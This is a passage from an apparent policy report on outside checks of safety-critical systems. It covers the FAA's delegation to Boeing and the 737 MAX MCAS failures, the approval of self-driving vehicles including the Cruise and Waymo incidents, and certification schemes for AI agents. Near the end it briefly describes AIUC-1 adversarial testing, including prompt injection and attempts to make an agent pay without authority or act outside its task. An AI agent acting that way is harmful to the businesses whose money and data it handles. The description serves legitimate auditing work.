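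The minimum visits and the new powers look like the best place to start, since they would help even if clients still chose who checks their work. Independent allocation would remove the conflict of interest more completely, but it needs legislation and new bodies in a system short of inspectors. In its initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), the UK government accepted the panel's diagnosis and promised further analysis, with consultation where needed, before deciding on the remedies.

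## Aircraft: design approval and delegation to the manufacturer

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft. The manufacturer can't choose between inspectors, as an English housebuilder can. But the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegation. Delegation drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board.

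### Three approvals and the duties that follow

A type certificate approves a design. The manufacturer agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one, then carries out the analyses and test flights. A manufacturer that modifies an old design can apply for an amended certificate, and parts that the changes don't affect can often stay under older rules. The 737 received its original certificate in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative.

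A production certificate approves the factory's system for building copies of the design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a single aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It remains valid only while the operator maintains the aircraft properly.

Airlines and manufacturers must also report serious defects, such as fires and engine failures, usually within days. If the FAA concludes that other aircraft of the same type may have a dangerous defect, it issues an airworthiness directive, which requires a repair, an inspection or a new procedure. It can also ground the whole type.

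In the United States, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. The NTSB told the Senate that it works through safety recommendations and does not write operating standards or certify anyone. The FAA can reject its recommendations, but the NTSB has no approvals to defend, so it can criticise the FAA freely. It also publishes its findings, whereas forensic reports on card breaches usually stay private.

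### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers begin a safety assessment by asking what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, or operated when it shouldn't. The more severe the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The table follows *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the main rule for aircraft systems.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate |
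|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours, with no calculation required |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

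The billion comes from a simple division. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a target of less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could kill people, each can use up only a hundredth of that risk:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in total. A failure at the limit would then happen 0.3 times on average, and there would be a 74% chance that it never happened.

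A manufacturer cannot fly a billion test hours for each possible failure, so it has to argue from the design. Suppose a system fails dangerously only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if one failure in every thousand has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, the rate rises to about one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit.

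The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the arithmetic alone. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, apart from some extremely implausible cases, and that manufacturers justify their data and assumptions, including how quickly pilots will notice a problem and respond.

### Tracing software to its requirements

Software doesn't wear out as a sensor does. A programming mistake is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise, so engineers have no good way to give it a failure rate. Instead, they control the development process, which is more demanding when a mistake could have more severe consequences.

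The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the FAA and its European counterpart accept. Suppose a system is allowed to push the aircraft's nose down only when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off, the nose is too high and two sensors agree. Developers trace each of these conditions to more detailed requirements, then to the code and to tests. Reviewers also trace the code back to the requirements, to find code that no requirement calls for.

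For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The four conditions have 16 possible combinations, but five tests are enough: one with all four true, and four with a different condition false each time. These tests can reveal that a programmer forgot to check the flaps, but not that an engineer never thought to require that the sensors agree, because there is then no requirement to trace.

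The chain breaks earlier with a learned model. If a manufacturer trains a neural network to recognise runways in camera images, the network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, and nobody can identify which ones implement "recognise a wet runway at dusk". Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because processing a single image can run nearly all of it, whether or not the network recognises the runway.

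The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to replace part of the tracing with what it calls learning assurance. The developer specifies the operating domain (for the runway system, the airports, weather and light in which it may be used) and shows that the training data represent it. The developer then tests the model on separate data and checks that it still performs as expected when running on the aircraft's computer. EASA set out this approach in a 2024 concept paper covering systems that assist or work alongside a human. In November 2025 it published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, with comments open until February 2026.

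The FAA's 2024 roadmap also takes a gradual approach and distinguishes models frozen before approval from those that keep learning in service. A frozen model at least remains the one the regulator approved. Learning assurance is a sensible response to the tracing problem, but it provides a different kind of evidence. It can show that a model performed well on a representative sample, which is far from showing that a dangerous error will occur less than once in a billion hours. For critical functions, a simple conventional program that can overrule the model would be easier to approve.

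### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In some steep manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

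The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the aircraft's next flight. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser problem or how the crew had dealt with it.

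The next morning, 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The two accidents killed 346 passengers and crew, and an Indonesian diver died during the recovery.

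### How Boeing classed the hazard

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in ordinary flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The rules for a major failure allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out that design.

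Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test, but the House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to report the test, and the investigators saw this as a reason to change them.

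In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far. Boeing kept the system's lower hazard rating and so avoided more complex safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

The software did roughly what its detailed requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous. No investigation has blamed the crashes on a coding error. The NTSB found that the crews faced several alarms at once and did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would.

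### What the FAA did not know

FAA staff involved in the flight tests knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not, according to Courthouse News. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

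Boeing had played down the novelty of MCAS from early on. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if staff presented MCAS as a new function. Staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an employee representing the FAA agreed. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the FAA relied on manufacturers to tell it which changes were significant. Boeing therefore had considerable influence over how closely the FAA examined MCAS.

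The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House investigators considered this proof that the process was flawed, since it had allowed a compliant model to crash twice in five months. That seems right, though the process would also have worked better if Boeing had been more open.

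The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash was also too weak. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive requiring new flight manual instructions for a runaway stabiliser, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), written by American and foreign aviation experts. The directive didn't mention MCAS. The following month, an FAA analysis estimated that without a permanent fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

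The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, later than China, the EU and Canada. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Shepardson (2021). The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American regulators have relied on manufacturers' engineers to help approve aircraft designs for decades. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who stayed on the company's payroll but dealt directly with FAA specialists. From 2009, large manufacturers moved to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the company itself ran the unit that did this work and chose its staff. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

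Boeing's representatives raised the right questions about MCAS. One asked in 2015 whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and one raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activations. Boeing didn't resolve either problem, and the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. The House investigators found four cases in which representatives had failed to act in the FAA's interest, though not all four cases broke FAA rules.

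In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. But even if only a few people are pressured, it matters when they are deciding whether a flight-control system is safe.

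Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on its representatives, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was investigating continued pressure after the crashes.

### The 2020 law and the 2024 door plug

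The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed by Congress in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve the individuals a company chooses for its delegated unit, and can impose larger fines for interfering with them. It must also check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. In its 2024 guidance on aircraft systems, the FAA accordingly asks manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond.

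These reforms concentrated on design, but the next serious accident resulted from a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Boeing workers had opened the panel, called a door plug, so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts securing it. The workers had also failed to record opening it, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA's surveillance had been ineffective.

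Delegation of the final certificate can't explain this failure. The FAA had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors approved the Alaska aircraft. When they did, the cabin wall already hid the missing bolts, much as later building work hides a faulty drain.

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June 2025, and from 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which would give the FAA inspectors more time to watch production. Weeks before this change, the FAA had proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member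 of the delegated unit to approve a MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

### Could the FAA do without delegation?

The FAA would struggle to do all the work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than outsiders can, and they can find faults early, when they are cheap to fix. Flying became much safer over decades of delegation, although that doesn't show that delegation was the cause.

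The international panel that reviewed the MAX also concluded that, if the FAA is sufficiently involved, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found too few FAA specialists on the programme.

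*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares audit regimes in nine industries. It describes public bodies in aviation as heavily involved in designing the checks and in collecting and judging the evidence. That is true of the FAA's legal role, but for much of the MAX, Boeing's staff collected and judged the evidence.

The case for delegation is strongest for routine work on familiar technology, where the FAA already knows what good evidence looks like. It is much weaker for a new function whose hazard rating depends on untested assumptions. If that rating is too low, all the work that follows is held to too low a standard, so the FAA should keep those decisions itself.

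The old direct link between company engineers and FAA specialists seems worth restoring for the work the FAA does delegate. An expert panel created by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the scope for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against engineers through pay and the rankings used to decide layoffs. FAA approval of each appointment doesn't remove that threat, because Boeing still controls what happens to the engineer afterwards.

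## Self-driving vehicles: approving a machine that makes its own decisions

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice a fault in MCAS and begin to correct it within seconds. The maker of a driverless taxi can't rely on anyone to do this, because the passenger has no controls and may be asleep. The software has to detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out. Regulators therefore have to judge how the software drives as well as how well the car is built. This makes self-driving vehicles the closest precedent for approving an AI agent.

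### From the car to its driver

Governments have traditionally checked cars and drivers separately. Engineers approve a car's brakes, lights and seat belts, and an examiner tests the person who will drive it. The British driving test takes about 40 minutes, and a learner meets only a few hazards in that time. The examiner can still assume that someone who stops for a child at a crossing would also stop for a child chasing a ball. That assumption is unsafe for software, which may handle one scene well and fail on another that a person would consider almost identical.

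An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that does all the driving under stated conditions. European regulators now approve this system as well as the vehicle. The European Union's rules treat such systems as too complex to approve on performance tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document why its system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

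The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. A 2018 Act let ministers list vehicles as automated, but they had listed none by June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) of the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. A car that steers itself but needs its driver to stay alert doesn't qualify.

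Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles, written to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careless drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as careful ones. If careful drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is

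0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

A system with 1.2 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

The government's draft has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that officials will use them to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and later to assess how the self-driving fleet performs.

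An authorisation specifies the vehicle's self-driving features and where and when each may operate. It also names an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If the vehicle can travel without someone on board who is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys and deal with breakdowns.

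Suppose a driverless taxi in Leeds runs a red light. If the software misread the signal, the regulator could fine the authorised entity, require it to correct the fault or withdraw its authorisation. If the operator had sent the taxi out with a damaged camera, the operator would be responsible for that. The passenger would not be responsible in either case. In a private car that drives itself only on motorways, the person in the driving seat also cannot be prosecuted for how the system drives, but must take over when prompted and keep the car insured and roadworthy.

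The Act makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold required information. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Ministers must also monitor the vehicles in use and report every year. Inspectors will investigate incidents to find the causes, without assigning blame or liability, much as air accident investigators do. Engineers are more likely to speak openly to an inspector who does not assign blame. Finding the cause matters a great deal when every car in the fleet runs the same software.

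### A permit that nobody had used

Most of this framework isn't yet operating. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government expects to complete the framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

In the meantime, companies can apply to a pilot scheme for driverless taxis and buses, which opened on 22 May 2026 (Department for Transport, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). An operator has to pass national safety checks and get consent from the local transport authority (Transport for London in the capital). *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) discusses criteria for local consent that go beyond safe driving, including congestion, access for disabled people and how the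 vehicles deal with emergency services.

Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, launched London's first robotaxi service in September with ordinary minicab licences, which legally require a human driver, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The driver keeps their hands off the wheel unless they need to intervene. The service did not use the new permit. Waymo, the American market leader, had hoped to open a full London service by September, but it lacked approval and is now unlikely to start before 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026).

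### Has the UN regulation been adopted?

A United Nations forum on vehicle standards voted on 24 June 2026 for the first international rules on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts with different legal effects.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. Each government decides how much of the regulation to put into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals.

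Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members of the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. In early December 2026 it was therefore legally still a draft, though governments had voted for it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after publication, which was too early for this regulation.

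### What the UN rules ask of a manufacturer

Both texts rely more on how the manufacturer manages safety than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must supply four main kinds of evidence.

- **An audited safety management system.** This covers the company's processes from development until the vehicles leave service. An auditor might pick one software update and trace who assessed its risks, which tests they ran and who approved its release.
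- **A safety case.** This has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation.** A track lets engineers repeat a dangerous event, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a van. Road tests expose the system to events that nobody planned, and simulation can vary one event thousands of times. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible, for instance by comparing simulated braking distances with real ones.
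- **Monitoring and reporting in service.** The manufacturer investigates safety problems, reports them to the authorities and uses the findings to update its list of hazards. The vehicle must also record safety-related data in a form that investigators can retrieve.

Like the British Act, the rules use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, but they don't define that driver numerically. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the global text, reports a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark and that several methods be acceptable, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). One company might compare its system with a mathematical model of a good driver's reactions, while another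 might check for particular behaviour, such as slowing down near a school.

This flexibility allows for new technology, but it leaves much to the judgment of whoever reviews the evidence. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can seek approval in one country and use it in others, so one lenient authority could weaken the whole system. Common guidance should help, but the forum will not vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

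### An operating domain and its safety case

A driverless taxi service in an imaginary town might have an operating domain that covers mapped streets with speed limits of up to 40 mph, by day and night, in dry weather or moderate rain. The domain excludes motorways, snow and heavy rain. The booking system can refuse an airport trip that needs the motorway, but heavy rain or snow may start after a trip has begun.

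At ten past three, moderate rain turns into a downpour. The taxi has to detect that it is about to leave its domain and find a safe place to stop. Braking at once in the middle of a junction would be dangerous, so the taxi must be able to drive in heavy rain for perhaps a minute, even though it can't accept passengers in those conditions.

The top claim of the safety case might be that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk within this domain. The manufacturer then has to support several narrower claims: the taxi can recognise the edges of the domain, handle hazards inside it and reach a safe stop when something fails. For the downpour, suppose the manufacturer offers these estimates:

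- A taxi meets unexpected heavy rain once in 20,000 miles.
- It fails to recognise the rain as too heavy once in 500 such cases.
- One in 50 of those failures leads to an injury.

If all three are right, this hazard causes one injury in

20,000 × 500 × 50 = 500 million miles

If the manufacturer's target for all injuries is one per million miles, heavy rain uses up only 0.2% of it.

A reviewer should ask where each number came from. Weather records might support the first. The second might come from tests with sprinklers on a track, which don't reproduce the spray from a passing lorry. If the taxi really fails to recognise heavy rain in one case out of five, the hazard causes one injury every 5 million miles, which is 20% of the injuries the target allows. The manufacturer would then have to improve the rain detection or stop sending out taxis when the forecast is poor. Adding motorways would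 mean reviewing much more of the safety argument again, because stopping in a traffic lane is far more dangerous at 70 mph.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking approval writes it. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A good reviewer has to look for evidence the manufacturer omitted, which takes nearly as much expertise as building the system.

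### Self-certification and state permits in the United States

The US government doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes but include no test of how well software drives. Once vehicles are on the road, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and can order recalls.

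NHTSA invited comments on the UN text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into federal rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA also began collecting comments in July 2026 for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and roadworks. The comment period runs until July 2027.

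States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and some require little. California is stricter. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, while another agency regulates passenger services.

The DMV can also narrow the operating domain of a service it has approved. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway. In another incident, a Waymo car seemed to try to get past a rolling police roadblock. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company from California's freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere in the country but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

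Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June because a software fault could lead them into closed freeway construction zones, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. The recall evidently had not fully solved the problem. The DMV's restriction was quick and left the rest of the service running, but it depended on people noticing incidents.

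### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received permission in August 2023 to run a paid driverless service throughout San Francisco at all hours. On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

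Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but this time a person was under the car. An attentive human driver would probably have realised that and stayed still.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV said that Cruise's staff showed it video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which the DMV later learned about from another government agency. Cruise said that it had played the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, also hired by Cruise, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. Staff had intended to show the video rather than describe the dragging themselves, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership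 and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof of a plan to deceive the DMV.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. It later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

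The permit gave the DMV power over Cruise, which could not operate in California without it. But the officials relied on the company to show them what had happened, as the FAA relied on Boeing to explain MCAS. The UN rules on data recorders would help here only if regulators could obtain the recording themselves and had staff who could interpret it.

### How safe are driverless cars?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which has driven far more miles without a human driver than any other American company. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2024 that its cars had 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles. They extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in 2025 and found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

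Another study, by Waymo and staff of the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims covering 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, which is a more demanding comparison because it removes much of the advantage Waymo gets from having new cars.

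The percentage for injuries is based on two claims against Waymo, compared with about 26 that the researchers would have expected against human drivers. If 26 is right, a standard 95% range for the true reduction runs from about 72% to 99%. In the earlier example of careful and careless drivers, even a system with 72% fewer crashes than average would have about 0.4 crashes per million miles, well below the careful driver's rate of one.

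Waymo employees helped write all of these studies, and the mileage figures come from the company. Outsiders can check part of the work, because Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA and the insurance study used an insurer's data on human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compared the types of crash across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but comparing crash types can't show whether driverless cars crash less often.

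Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. They provide little evidence about other companies' cars, and deaths are too rare per mile to compare using these studies. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the miles in both the larger crash study and the insurance study were driven, so neither is good evidence about the freeway driving that California has now restricted.

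No auditor appears to have published an opinion on Waymo's safety figures like the one on a listed company's accounts. Waymo has hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, to audit some of its safety programmes, but that is different from verifying a crash rate. The outside reviews of Cruise were unusually detailed, but Cruise commissioned them after the harm had occurred.

### What made approval possible

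Driving is a single task, though street scenes vary widely. A self-driving taxi has to reach an address by steering, braking, accelerating and signalling, without hitting anyone or breaking the law. Engineers can exclude conditions that the system handles badly, such as snow, and check whether the taxi stays within those limits.

Many of the criteria for approving a self-driving car come from existing traffic law, which already sets out most of what the car should do. A regulator doesn't have to invent rules about red lights or speed limits. The law still leaves room for judgement, for example when a driver has to cross a solid white line to get round a broken-down van.

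Regulators can compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers. Police and insurers have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so researchers can estimate how many crashes they would have had over the distance a self-driving fleet has driven. The public also already accepts some risk from human drivers, so regulators can approve a system that will sometimes crash. Even so, the UN rules took about ten years to prepare, and governments agreed on them without setting a maximum crash rate.

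## Certificates now sold for AI agents

An AI agent that pays invoices has no equivalent of traffic law to obey, and there is no national record of human mistakes to compare it with. Firms that sell agents still have to convince their customers, and they can buy three kinds of outside check. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, a SOC 2 report covers a service provider's controls, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent.

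Suppose the toy maker now rents its invoice agent from a software vendor that has passed all three. The toy maker wants to know whether the agent will pay a forged invoice that lists a new bank account.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to deal with them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies the omissions in writing.

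A certification body first reads the vendor's documents, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether people follow what the documents say. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. For the invoice agent, an auditor might ask whether the vendor had considered forged invoices, who was responsible for that risk and what they had done about it. Because there is no pass mark for payments, a vendor could be certified even if its agent still pays some forged invoices.

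ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including on auditors' knowledge of AI and how long an audit should take. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against all three schemes, the American accreditation body ANAB accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

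### SOC 2 and the service provider

SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accountant tests the provider's controls against criteria in up to five categories: security, which is compulsory, and availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which are optional. The result is the accountant's opinion inside a long report, though people often call it SOC 2 certification. The provider usually shows the report to customers in confidence.

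A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any failures. Suppose the accountant checks 25 employees who left the vendor last year and finds that two could still log in a month after leaving. The accountant may still give a clean opinion, but the toy maker can see the two failures in the report and ask the vendor about them.

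Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category most relevant to wrong payments by an agent that handles money, but it is optional. It covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorized. Percipience (2026), which supplies data software to insurers, announced a Type 1 report covering only security, availability and confidentiality. That is not improper, but a customer who saw only "SOC 2 compliant" on a website might assume that someone had checked the accuracy of the processing.

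The AICPA is revising the criteria. It published a draft in October 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the new criteria to be shorter and to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### An AIUC-1 certification, step by step

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed AIUC-1. Insurance Journal reported that the San Francisco start-up launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. The standard has more than 50 controls under six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. For a customer service agent, these controls might cover prompt injection (security) and invented refund policies (reliability).

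Sensiba carried out its first AIUC-1 audit in 2026 for Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. According to Sensiba (2026), AIUC had given it provisional accreditation in the summer and observed the audit before granting full accreditation. Accreditation bodies use this method, known as a witness audit, with other kinds of assessor.

The vendor first names the agent it wants certified. Sensiba recommends a gap assessment at this stage, which compares the agent's existing controls with the standard. The auditor then examines the production code, configuration and logs. AIUC gives an example in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. To address the risk that an agent pays a refund it has no authority to pay, the auditor would look for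 settings that restrict which tools the agent can call, limits on the number or value of transactions, and a record of every call. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, which is optional for the vendor.

AIUC itself then tests the agent. Schellman (2026), the first auditor AIUC authorised, says these tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. In the refund example, a tester would try to make the agent pay without authority, read restricted data or make decisions outside its task.

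Finally, AIUC reviews the auditor's evidence together with its own results and decides whether to issue a certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

This is much closer to what the toy maker wants to know, because a tester can give the vendor's agent a forged invoice and see whether it requests a payment. But Sensiba's announcement about Cresta contains no test results or list of faults, so outsiders have learned little more about Cresta's agents than they did about Bretton's from the Kaufman Rossin validation. Chris Roe, the Sensiba partner in charge, called Cresta an ideal client because it takes the safety of its agents very seriously. That probably made for a good first audit, but a weaker test of how Sensiba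 would handle a client with missing logs and a deadline.

### What the certificate covers

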